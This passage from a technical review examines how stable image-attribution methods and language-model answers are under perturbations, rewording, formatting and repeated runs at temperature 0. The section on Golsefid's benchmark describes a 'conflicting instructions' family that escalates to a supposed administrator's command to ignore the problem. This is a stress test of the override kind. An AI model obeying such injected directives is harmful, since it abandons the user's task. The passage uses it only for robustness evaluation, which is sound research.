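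Here the agents' answers stayed the same and the marking changed, so the coefficient of 0.82 measures the stability of the leaderboard, not of any agent.

### Rankings of pixels in the Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Spearman's coefficient is more established in research on explanations. An attribution method scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's prediction, and these scores rank the pixels. If brightening a photograph of a cat leaves the prediction at "cat" but moves the highest-scoring pixels from the ears to the carpet, a user has reason to distrust the explanation.

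Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested four such methods:

- Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from the signals in one of the network's last layers and enlarges it to the size of the picture.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the picture.
- GradientSHAP does something similar with random sampling.
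- LIME divides the picture into about 100 patches, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the network's responses.

They applied these methods to four networks and about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. Each image had five altered versions: one rotated by 15 degrees, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, one brightened by half, one with added noise, and one compressed as a JPEG of quality 40.

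Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared two explanations only if the network's top prediction was the same for both versions of the image. An explanation is specific to a prediction, so if the prediction changes from cat to lynx, the important pixels should change too. Without this filter, a stability score would reflect changes in predictions as well as instability in the explanations. They report that up to 99% of the pairs would have involved a changed prediction.

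Three measures compare the two maps for each pair that passed. Structural similarity compares their brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Spearman's coefficient compares the order of all 150,528 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The Jaccard index compares the 100 highest values. The composite score is the average of the three, with Spearman's coefficient first converted to a scale from 0 to 1 by the formula (ρ + 1)/2.

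The table gives the results for ImageNet. The published Spearman figures are evidently the converted ones, because the three columns average to the composite score only if the Spearman figures are converted. The values in the ordinary coefficient column come from reversing the conversion.

| Method | Structural similarity | Spearman, converted | Spearman, ordinary | Jaccard, top 100 | Composite |
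|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Unrelated rankings score 0.5 on the converted scale. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking of features as comparatively well preserved at 0.58, but that is equivalent to an ordinary coefficient of 0.16, which means the two rankings have little in common. The same is true for Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, and only Grad-CAM keeps most of its order.

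The three measures give different information. LIME's structural similarity is half that of GradientSHAP, although their Spearman coefficients are almost the same. Grad-CAM keeps nearly the whole order of the pixels, but its Jaccard index of 0.314 means roughly 48 of the 100 highest-valued pixels are the same in both maps, compared with about 11 for Integrated Gradients.

Grad-CAM's lead comes partly from its low resolution. For the convolutional networks, its map has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the picture, and enlarging the map smooths the transitions between cells. Small local changes therefore tend to average out. The gradient methods produce much grainier maps. Binder and colleagues proved that unrelated noise in two maps is enough to bring their structural similarity close to zero, so a low score may reflect graininess more than a change in which parts of the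 picture matter. Stability also doesn't make an explanation correct because, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out, a method could highlight the same irrelevant pixels every time.

### How far the suite's results can be trusted

The share of pairs that passed the filter varies widely with the type of change. According to the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, the four networks' predictions stayed the same on 70% to 73% of the noisy ImageNet pictures and on 36% to 68% of the rotated ones. Each network's predictions stayed the same on fewer than 0.1% of the shifted, brightened and compressed pictures.

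These last figures are hard to believe. Shifman and Weiss found that random shifts of up to 9 pixels flip about 8% of ResNet50's predictions, and a shift of 20 pixels shouldn't raise that to more than 99.9%. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black strip left by the shift caused the changes, but rotation leaves black corners, and most predictions stayed the same under rotation in three of the four networks. An error in preparing the shifted, brightened and compressed images would explain the pattern better. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary perturbations change predictions, although the argument for the filter doesn't depend on it.

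The low retention also affects the scores. The supplement's average for each network weights all five perturbations equally, so three-fifths of the ImageNet average comes from conditions with hardly any pairs. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mark these conditions as unreliable. They also report that the smallest set of retained pairs has 553, but 0.1% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images is only 10. Their retention averages by dataset aren't comparable, because the 63.3% for ImageNet matches the average for rotation and noise alone, whereas the 11.5% for CIFAR-10 includes all five perturbations. Over all five, ImageNet's average would be about 25%.

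Rotation and noise have enough pairs for a fairer comparison. The next table averages the supplement's composite scores over the four networks.

| Method | ImageNet, rotation | ImageNet, noise | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

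Grad-CAM remains the most stable method throughout, although its average ImageNet score over all five perturbations differs between the supplement (0.81) and the main results (0.72).

The paper's other main conclusion is that rotation disturbs explanations more than noise does, with every method and dataset. That holds on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the two gradient methods score slightly higher under rotation. The comparison also penalizes explanations that work well. If a picture of a cat turns by 15 degrees, a good explanation should turn with it. The suite compares the two maps pixel by pixel without turning the second one back, so even an explanation that follows the cat perfectly gets a lower score. Rotating the second map back before the comparison would separate movement of the picture from a real change in the explanation.

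On two of the three datasets, the predictions had little meaning. For CIFAR-10, the networks still chose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gave each network a new final layer with 80 classes but did no further training, so its predictions were presumably arbitrary. The ImageNet results are therefore the most informative for someone who wants to explain a working classifier.

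### The same explanations under different measures

A researcher who calls an explanation unstable has to choose a similarity measure and a threshold, and these choices can decide the result. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, tested this on text with LIME, which ranks the words of a document by their importance to the prediction. In one example, the altered version of a complaint about heartburn and vomiting replaces "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". The similarity between the explanations for the two versions was 0.50 by the footrule, 0.72 by the Jaccard index and 0.90 by a Jaccard index that weights the words by importance.

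The main experiment used an automated attack that replaced words with near-synonyms, without changing the classifier's prediction, until the similarity of the explanations fell below a threshold. Burger and colleagues ran 50 attacks for each combination of nine measures and four thresholds on each of two sets of texts, one of tweets and one of descriptions of medical symptoms. The table shows how many attacks reduced the similarity below 50%.

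| Measure | Tweets | Symptom descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 88% | 98% |
| Jaccard index, weighted by importance | 0% | 2% |
| Footrule similarity | 83% | 92% |
| Footrule similarity, weighted by importance | 43% | 60% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 29% | 20% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7% | 8% |

LIME's explanations of the symptom descriptions look unstable in nearly every case or in almost none, depending on the measure. This is partly because a similarity of 50% means something different on each scale. Replacing a third of the words in the list lowers the unweighted Jaccard index to 50%, even if none of those words matters much. LIME also samples at random, so its explanations vary between runs on an unchanged text. Burger and colleagues note that this variation can look like an effect of the attack when the measure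 is sensitive. With 50 attacks per cell, chance alone could shift a percentage by up to about 14 points, far less than the largest differences in the table.

The table leaves out the measure that Burger and colleagues call Kendall's tau, under which nearly every attack succeeded. Their published formula counts the positions where the two lists have different words, while Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of words are in opposite order. If the last of five words moves to the front, all five positions differ, so their formula gives a similarity of 0. But six of the ten pairs keep their order, so the real tau is 0.2. The high success rate is therefore no reason to think Kendall's tau is too sensitive.

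Rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 is the easiest measure to interpret. Two lists with the same first word score at least 0.69, whatever follows, and two lists with different first words score at most 0.5. An attack can therefore reach the 60% threshold only by displacing the most important word. The success rates were 40% for the tweets and 24% for the symptom descriptions at both the 50% and 60% thresholds. These rates are the shares of texts in which the attack changed the top word in the explanation's ranking.

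## Language models given the same question in different words

Most of the experiments described so far altered pictures and compared classes from a fixed list. A large language model receives a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Text has no natural smallest step like a one-pixel shift, and rewording a question may change its meaning. The reply is free text, so an investigator has to extract an answer from it before counting flips. Careless extraction can make a stable model look erratic, and researchers disagree about how much of the reported instability it caused.

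### What counts as a small change to a text

A change to a question counts as a perturbation only if it preserves the question's meaning, however many characters it alters. Adding "not" to "Which of these mushrooms is safe to eat?" changes four characters and reverses the right answer, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without affecting it. *POSIX* (2024) accordingly defines prompt sensitivity by variations that preserve the intent of the prompt, though someone still has to check that each variation does so.

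Formatting changes mostly avoid this problem, because the words stay the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) defined a grammar of formats that differ only in capital letters, spacing, separators such as colons, and the numbering of options. They found that accuracy doesn't change in a regular way as these small edits accumulate. For each of 24 tasks, they sampled 300 chains of three formats, with one edit between neighbours, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along each chain. It did so in 32.4% of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, close to the 33.3% expected for three different numbers in random order. These edits don't suit a degradation profile like Swingler's, which tracks accuracy as an image gets steadily worse, because they have no direction.

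### Extracting the answer

Suppose a model answers three phrasings of a question with "B", "The answer is B" and "(B) Paris". A program that accepts only replies beginning with "B" would record one right answer and two wrong ones, although the model chose the same option each time. Researchers use several methods to decide what a reply means:

- Prefix matching checks whether the reply begins with the expected answer, ignoring capitals and spacing.
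- Probability ranking ignores the written reply. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted answers and takes the highest, which may not be the answer the model would have written.
- Word overlap gives partial credit. In an example from Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".
- A judge, which is a second language model, reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the two answers match.

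The method used to score answers affects how sensitive a model appears. Sclar and colleagues found that a single formatting edit changed accuracy by at least 5 percentage points in 24% of cases under prefix matching, but in only 11% under probability ranking.

### Seven families of changes at five levels

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) started from 100 grade-school maths problems. Each has one correct number as its answer, which makes marking easier. A language model then generated altered versions in seven families, each with five levels.

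| Family | Change to the problem | What rises with the level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic variation | Different wording | Share of the text that differs |
| Input quality | Misspellings and other noise | Density of errors |
| Structure and format | Different layout, same words | Amount of disruption |
| Context interference | Irrelevant but plausible sentences | Amount of distracting text |
| Context load | Unneeded material on the same topic | Amount of padding |
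| Conflicting instructions | Added directives that contradict the task | Force, from a mild suggestion to a supposed administrator's command |
| Knowledge boundary | No answer exists any more | Nothing, as each level is a different kind of impossibility |

The first six families should leave the right answer unchanged. The seventh changes it to a refusal, so it is not a perturbation in the same sense. Its five levels are missing information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, an invented entity and an impossible premise.

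Automatic checks rejected versions that had lost a number or changed the meaning, and 4,473 of 5,673 candidates passed. Language models judged whether the meaning had changed, and Golsefid acknowledges that people still need to validate a sample of those judgements.

For each version, Golsefid also measured the size of the change:

s = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. If padding doubles a problem's length, T is three times the original length and M equals the original length, so s = 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. This number sets the level in the first five families. A version requested at level 3 counts as level 2 if that is where its measured size falls. The boundaries between levels differ by family, so level 3 of misspelling and level 3 of padding are not equally severe.

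### A stability score that depends on correct answers

Golsefid's stability score gives more weight to larger changes:

stability = Σ(cᵢ × sᵢ) / Σsᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer to version i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For unanswerable questions, a judge gives a mark between 0 and 1. The next table applies the formula to an invented problem whose correct answer is 18, with three versions of sizes 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

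| Answer to the original | Answers to the versions | Same as the original answer | Accuracy on the versions | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18, 18, 12 | 67% | 67% | 0.40 |
| 18 | 12, 18, 18 | 67% | 67% | 0.90 |
| 12 | 12, 12, 12 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 12 | 18, 18, 18 | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The first two rows have equal accuracy but different scores because of the weighting. The last two rows show that the score depends on staying correct, not just on giving the same answer. A model that never changes its wrong answer scores 0, and one that changes its answer on every version can score 1. In the terms Hendrycks and Dietterich used for images, the score measures something closer to corruption robustness than to stability.

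The weights also fit some families better than others. For conflicting instructions, the level depends on how forceful the directive is, but the weight still depends on how many characters it adds. A long, polite suggestion can therefore receive more weight than a short command to ignore the problem.

Golsefid defines the collapse point as the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. The threshold is 78.4% for o4-mini, which solved 98.0% of the originals, and 57.8% for phi4-mini, which solved 72.3%. The next table gives each stability score, followed by the collapse point if there was one.

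| Family | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Semantic variation | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Input quality | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 (level 2) |
| Structure and format | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Context interference | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 (level 1) | 0.73 |
| Context load | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 (level 3) | 0.78 |
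| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 (level 5) | 0.74 (level 5) | 0.69 (level 2) | 0.56 (level 4) |
| Knowledge boundary | 0.70 (level 3) | 0.66 (level 3) | 0.71 (level 3) | 0.77 (level 5) |

No model collapsed when the question was only reworded. The two stronger models also handled misspellings, formatting changes and extra text, and collapsed only on conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions. Irrelevant sentences and padding hurt gpt-4o-mini most, while misspellings hurt phi4-mini most. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

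With padding, phi4-mini scores 0.78, which is higher than its accuracy on the original problems. Some of its answers may have changed from wrong to right, which a flip count would record as instability. Or more of the padded versions may have come from easy problems. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The models recognized missing information in 92% to 95% of unanswerable questions. For impossible premises, the recognition rate was 7% to 8% for three models and 47% for phi4-mini, the weakest at solving the original problems. The collapse points in this family depend on the order of the levels. If impossible premises had come first, all four models would have collapsed at level 1.

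Those questions also affect the overall curves. Average accuracy fell between the original problems and level 5, from 98% to 65% for o4-mini, from 94% to 46% for gemini-2.5-flash, from 89% to 41% for gpt-4o-mini and from 72% to 41% for phi4-mini. Golsefid attributes the steep drop at level 5 mainly to impossible premises. Each point averages the tests that passed the checks at that level, so it depends on the mix of families as well as on the model.

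The way answers were extracted may also have affected the comparison. The program that read the answers looked for a number in a prescribed format and otherwise took the last number in the reply, so it would take 2 from "She earns $18 over 2 days". This matters more for gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini, which wrote out their solutions, than for the other two models, which returned only an answer. Golsefid doesn't report how often the program used the last number. The models also answered each altered version only once, so some changes may be variation between identical runs, which the next section covers.

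### When the whole reply is the answer

Many prompts ask for an explanation or advice, so there is no single number to extract. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 prompts in the style of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chat assistants. Each prompt had five altered versions, which were one or two edits away from the original and had an inserted word, a different word order or different punctuation. The model used greedy decoding, which means it always picked the most probable token. Its whole reply stayed identical in 5 of the 100 comparisons.

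The 95% of answers that changed may include some that changed only in wording. "The capital is Paris" and "Paris is the capital" fail an exact match although they give the same answer. A long reply also has many more chances to differ than a short one. If each token in a 200-token reply had an independent 1.5% chance of changing, the whole reply would stay identical with a probability of 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, compared with 98.5% for a one-token reply. Real changes aren't independent, because one different word can affect everything after it, so these figures only illustrate the effect of length.

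Maloyan therefore proposes comparing the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two lists of probabilities p and q with average m, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (in base 2) between two lists of token probabilities is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if no token has a positive probability in both. If a perturbation changes the probabilities of two tokens from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.09, although the top token is the same. If they change from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the top token changes, but the divergence is only 0.0003. The divergence can therefore be larger when the top token stays the same than when it switches between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

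Maloyan scores a prompt by averaging the divergence over the reply's tokens for each altered version and subtracting the largest average from 1. The final score is the mean over all prompts, so 1 means that no probabilities changed. The definition requires teacher forcing, in which the investigator feeds the model the original reply after the original prompt and again after the altered one, so that its predictions for each next token are compared at the same point in the same text.

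The experiment gave GPT-4o-mini a score of 0.115, with individual prompts scoring between 0.005 and 0.540. It compared two separately generated replies, without teacher forcing. If one reply contains an extra word, its later tokens no longer line up with those of the other, so the divergence rises even if the two replies mean much the same. The score may therefore be too low. Using only the 20 most probable tokens at each step has the opposite effect and raises the score, as Maloyan notes. Because the experiment used 20 prompts and has these two opposing errors, the result is more a demonstration of the method than an estimate of GPT-4o-mini's stability.

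Even with teacher forcing, a shift in probability from "big" to "large" would count as a change in the prediction, although the words mean nearly the same thing. Someone still has to compare the meaning of two long replies to find out whether they give the same answer.

### How far the internal state can move

Just before a language model produces a token, its last layer holds a list of numbers, the hidden state h, that summarizes the text so far. The model also stores a list of numbers wᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score zᵢ, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities oᵢ. A reworded prompt produces a different h. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, estimate how far h can move before the probabilities change by more than a chosen tolerance ε. Their token constraint bound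 is

δ = ε / √(Σ oᵢ² × ‖wᵢ − μ‖²),

where μ is the average of the lists wᵢ, weighted by probability. The square root measures how strongly the probabilities react to a small movement of h. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. In that case μ almost coincides with that token's list, and the squared probabilities of the others are tiny.

The bound treats the probabilities as changing in proportion to h, which is accurate only for very small movements. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 in their experiments, although two lists of probabilities can never be more than √2 apart. Their values are therefore useful for comparing prompts but not as literal safe distances.

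A large bound does not rule out a flip either. Suppose 100 tokens have almost equal probabilities and their lists all lie at a distance r from μ. The bound is then 10ε/r, about seven times the 1.4ε/r for two such tokens, yet the slightest movement can change the top token in both cases. The measurements on LLaMA-3.1-8B show the same effect. Over 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability and −0.40 with the margin between the top two scores. It rose with the margin only for a set of 360 confident predictions, with a correlation of 0.62.

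At the final layer, we can calculate the distance to the nearest flip exactly. Token k stays ahead of token j as long as h moves by less than (zₖ − zⱼ)/‖wₖ − wⱼ‖, and the distance to the nearest flip is the smallest of these values over all other tokens j. This is the relation between margin and sensitivity from the first section, applied to one layer.

Both calculations cover only the next token, and neither measures how far a particular rewording moves h. Liu and colleagues refined prompts to raise both the bound and the accuracy. On ambiguous questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the performance drop under perturbation fell from 30% to 10%. They describe these numbers as illustrative of trends. The refined prompts were also more accurate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of raising the bound. A high bound can also accompany a wrong answer. Adding "7 days"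 to a maths problem raised the bound from 8 to 47 and made the model's answer wrong.

### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Some of the early evidence for strong prompt sensitivity came from formatting tests. Sclar and colleagues tested models from the LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families on 53 tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format.

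Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested reply format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when answers were scored by probability ranking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the written replies, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

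The ranking of the models also became steadier. The next table gives the average Spearman coefficient between the rankings from different templates. Both scoring methods were applied to the same models.

| Benchmark | Rule-based scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
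| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Every row except the last compares only four models, so swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking lowers a coefficient from 1 to 0.8. On MATH, the rule-based program could recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, and it did as well as the judge. Careful extraction matters, but it doesn't always require a second language model.

To check the judge's verdicts, people marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These results support a weaker conclusion than Hua and colleagues' claim that templates have minimal impact on correctness, because at least one template changed the verdict on more than a quarter of the questions. Average accuracy can hide such changes when gains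 and losses cancel out, as they nearly did in *GUI-Perturbed*.

A question counts toward the 27% if even one of its 12 templates deviates, so the figure is not a flip rate. It may also leave out some flips, since two different wrong answers get the same verdict. On MATH, the templates also had different worked examples, so wording alone doesn't explain every change there.

Sclar and colleagues report the accuracy gap between the best and worst format, while Hua and colleagues mainly report standard deviations. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 values is typically about 3.3 standard deviations. For the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points, and 1.8 points corresponds to a gap of about 6. This is close to the median gap of 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues report, although the tasks and prompts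 were different.

The model that judges the replies can add some variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own replies on ARC-Challenge, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates, compared with 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

The evidence favours Hua and colleagues on the largest swings and much of the change in model rankings. However, they didn't rerun the 53 formatting tasks, so they haven't shown how much of the original 76-point gap came from scoring. Their human check also still found real changes on individual questions, especially hard ones. Golsefid's results are compatible with both findings. With a tolerant answer reader, rewording and formatting barely changed the average scores of o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, but those averages don't show how many individual answers changed.

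## Repeated runs: separating the effect of the input change from chance

Some classifiers change their answers even when the input stays the same, so a change that follows a perturbation may not be caused by it. This may be true of some of the changes in Golsefid's experiment. The noise floor is the rate at which answers differ between repeated runs on an unchanged input, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without it.

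Suppose a language model answers a question with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Two runs disagree with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Someone who adds a comma that has no effect and asks again will therefore see the answer flip 18% of the time. Ten runs of the same question all agree with a probability of 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰, or 35%.

### Where the chance comes from

| Source of chance | What varies | How to measure it |
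|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | Where the noise or the black boxes fall on a picture | Draw the perturbation again for the same picture |
| Random sampling of answers | Which token a language model picks | Ask the same question again |
| Numerical differences | The last digits of the scores | Repeat the run in another batch, on another server or on another day |
| Choice of test items | Which pictures or questions are in the test | Resample the items |
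| Retraining | The trained network itself | Train again with another random seed |

The sources of chance variation that matter depend on the claim. A hospital that uses one trained classifier can ignore variation from retraining until the next update, but a researcher who claims that a training method produces stable networks has to account for it.

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. At temperature 0 the program always takes the top token, which should make every run identical.

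### Ten runs at temperature 0

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested whether runs at temperature 0 are identical. They gave five language models eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each, and ran every combination ten times with the same prompts and a fixed random seed. Every model's accuracy varied between runs on at least one task. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points in accuracy.

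They define two total agreement rates for N runs:

- TARr@N is the percentage of questions for which all N raw replies are identical, character by character.
- TARa@N is the percentage of questions for which all N extracted answers are the same, so "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer".

Neither rate depends on whether the answers are correct. The next table gives both rates for 100 questions in college mathematics, with five worked examples in the prompt. The best possible accuracy counts a question as right if its answer was correct in any of the ten runs, and the worst possible accuracy only if it was correct in all ten.

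| Model | Worst possible accuracy | Median accuracy | Best possible accuracy | TARa@10 | TARr@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 38% | 39% | 89% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 69% | 88% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 22% | 54.5% | 85% | 25% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 22.5% | 50% | 22% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3% | 31.5% | 75% | 7% | 0% |

The best and worst figures combine answers from different runs, so Mixtral's 72-point gap, from 3% to 75%, is not the difference between two actual runs. Scores varied much less from run to run, because gains on some questions largely offset losses on others.

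The table also shows that GPT-4o gave more than one answer to 50 of the 100 questions. On 44 of them (88 minus 44), some runs were right and others wrong. On the other six, the model switched between wrong answers, which does not affect accuracy.

College mathematics was one of the least stable tasks. Answers varied less when the task was to judge whether a path ends where it began. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of those questions, and even Mixtral did so for 84.8%. Runs tended to agree less when replies were longer.

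Total agreement rates can be compared only if they use the same number of runs. For the model that answers A 90% of the time, the rate is 82% for two runs, 59% for five, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty, while the share of pairs of runs that disagree stays at 18%. The pairwise figure also distinguishes cases that have the same TARa@10. For example, TARa@10 is about 50% if half the questions always get the same answer and the other half get either of two answers with equal probability. It is also about 50% if every question gets its usual answer 93% of the time. In the first case 25% of pairs disagree, and in the second about 12% do.

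Atil and colleagues did not report standard deviations because the accuracies of 20 further runs did not follow a bell curve. They give a p-value below 10⁻⁹, which is impossibly small for 20 numbers tested against a bell curve with the same mean and spread, so they probably tested against a curve with a different mean or spread. Whether the accuracies follow a bell curve matters because independent changes on dozens of questions would produce roughly that shape. A real departure would suggest that many answers change together, for example when a provider moves the model to other hardware.

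### Small models and hosted models since 2025

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how random sampling affects models' answers. They asked each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers were the same. At 0.3, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were consistent on 53% to 79% of the general-knowledge questions, while three larger models were consistent on 96% to 99%.

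Average accuracy did not reveal this inconsistency. At temperature 1.0, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between runs, but the model was consistent on only half the questions.

Pinhanez and colleagues equate nine matching answers out of ten with a reliability of 99%, but a model that gives its usual answer only 90% of the time has a 74% chance of giving it at least nine times in ten runs (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1). Ten runs can therefore reveal an unstable answer but are too few to show that an answer is very stable.

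Tests of commercial models in 2026 still found differences between repeated runs at temperature 0. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), ten repeats of each prompt gave exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are based on whole replies, so they are closer to TARr than to TARa. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini's remaining flips came from 7 of the 29 questions.

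Papers on new systems often report only the overall score from repeated runs. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a memory system for AI agents at temperature 0, in which the highest and lowest accuracies differ by 13 of 1,540 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. This small range shows that the overall accuracy is repeatable, but the number of questions whose answers changed between runs could be much larger than 13.

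Repeated runs on a single day can also miss variation between days. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes tests of 14 model deployments, with five runs on each of two days. In 13 of them, labels differed no more between the days than within a day. The exception was gemini-3.8-flash, which the researchers accessed through two Google services. Within each day, it gave every prompt the same label in all five runs, so a one-day test would have put the noise floor for its labels at zero. On the second day, however, the label had changed for one prompt through one service and for two through the other, although the model's name was the same.

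### How an unchanged input produces different scores

Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a neural network adds up millions of products, so the order can still affect its output.

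Servers with many users process several requests together in a batch. The batch size can change how the hardware splits up the additions, so a request's scores may depend on which other requests arrive at the same time. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the change in scores can reverse their order and alter the rest of the reply.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* reports a test of this on the researchers' own server. They sent 70 prompts repeatedly from eight programs at once. With a setting that makes the calculation independent of the batch, all 350 replies matched those from sending one request at a time. Without it, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. The setting made the run 18% longer. Atil and colleagues likewise got identical results when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without speed optimizations.

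Numerical differences mostly affect close decisions. When Kasa and colleagues changed the batches given to 16-bit text classifiers, 30.6% of labels changed where the margin was below 0.01, but only 0.18% where it was 0.25 or more. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly reports that token probabilities near 0 or 1 varied least on several types of processor. Models that wrote shorter replies were also less affected because fewer tokens could change.

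### Reporting flips in excess of the noise floor

Two papers from November 2026 show how to compare a flip rate with the noise floor. Both study compressed models, but the method works equally well for altered inputs.

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose from a fixed list of options. They used the same 2,400 questions each time and counted how many decisions changed when they altered only how they ran a model. The server programs in the table are llama.cpp and vLLM.

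| Change between two runs | Flips, 9-billion model | Flips, 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit version | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit version | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit version | 20 | 22 |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| A different routine for the same calculation | 10 | 14 |

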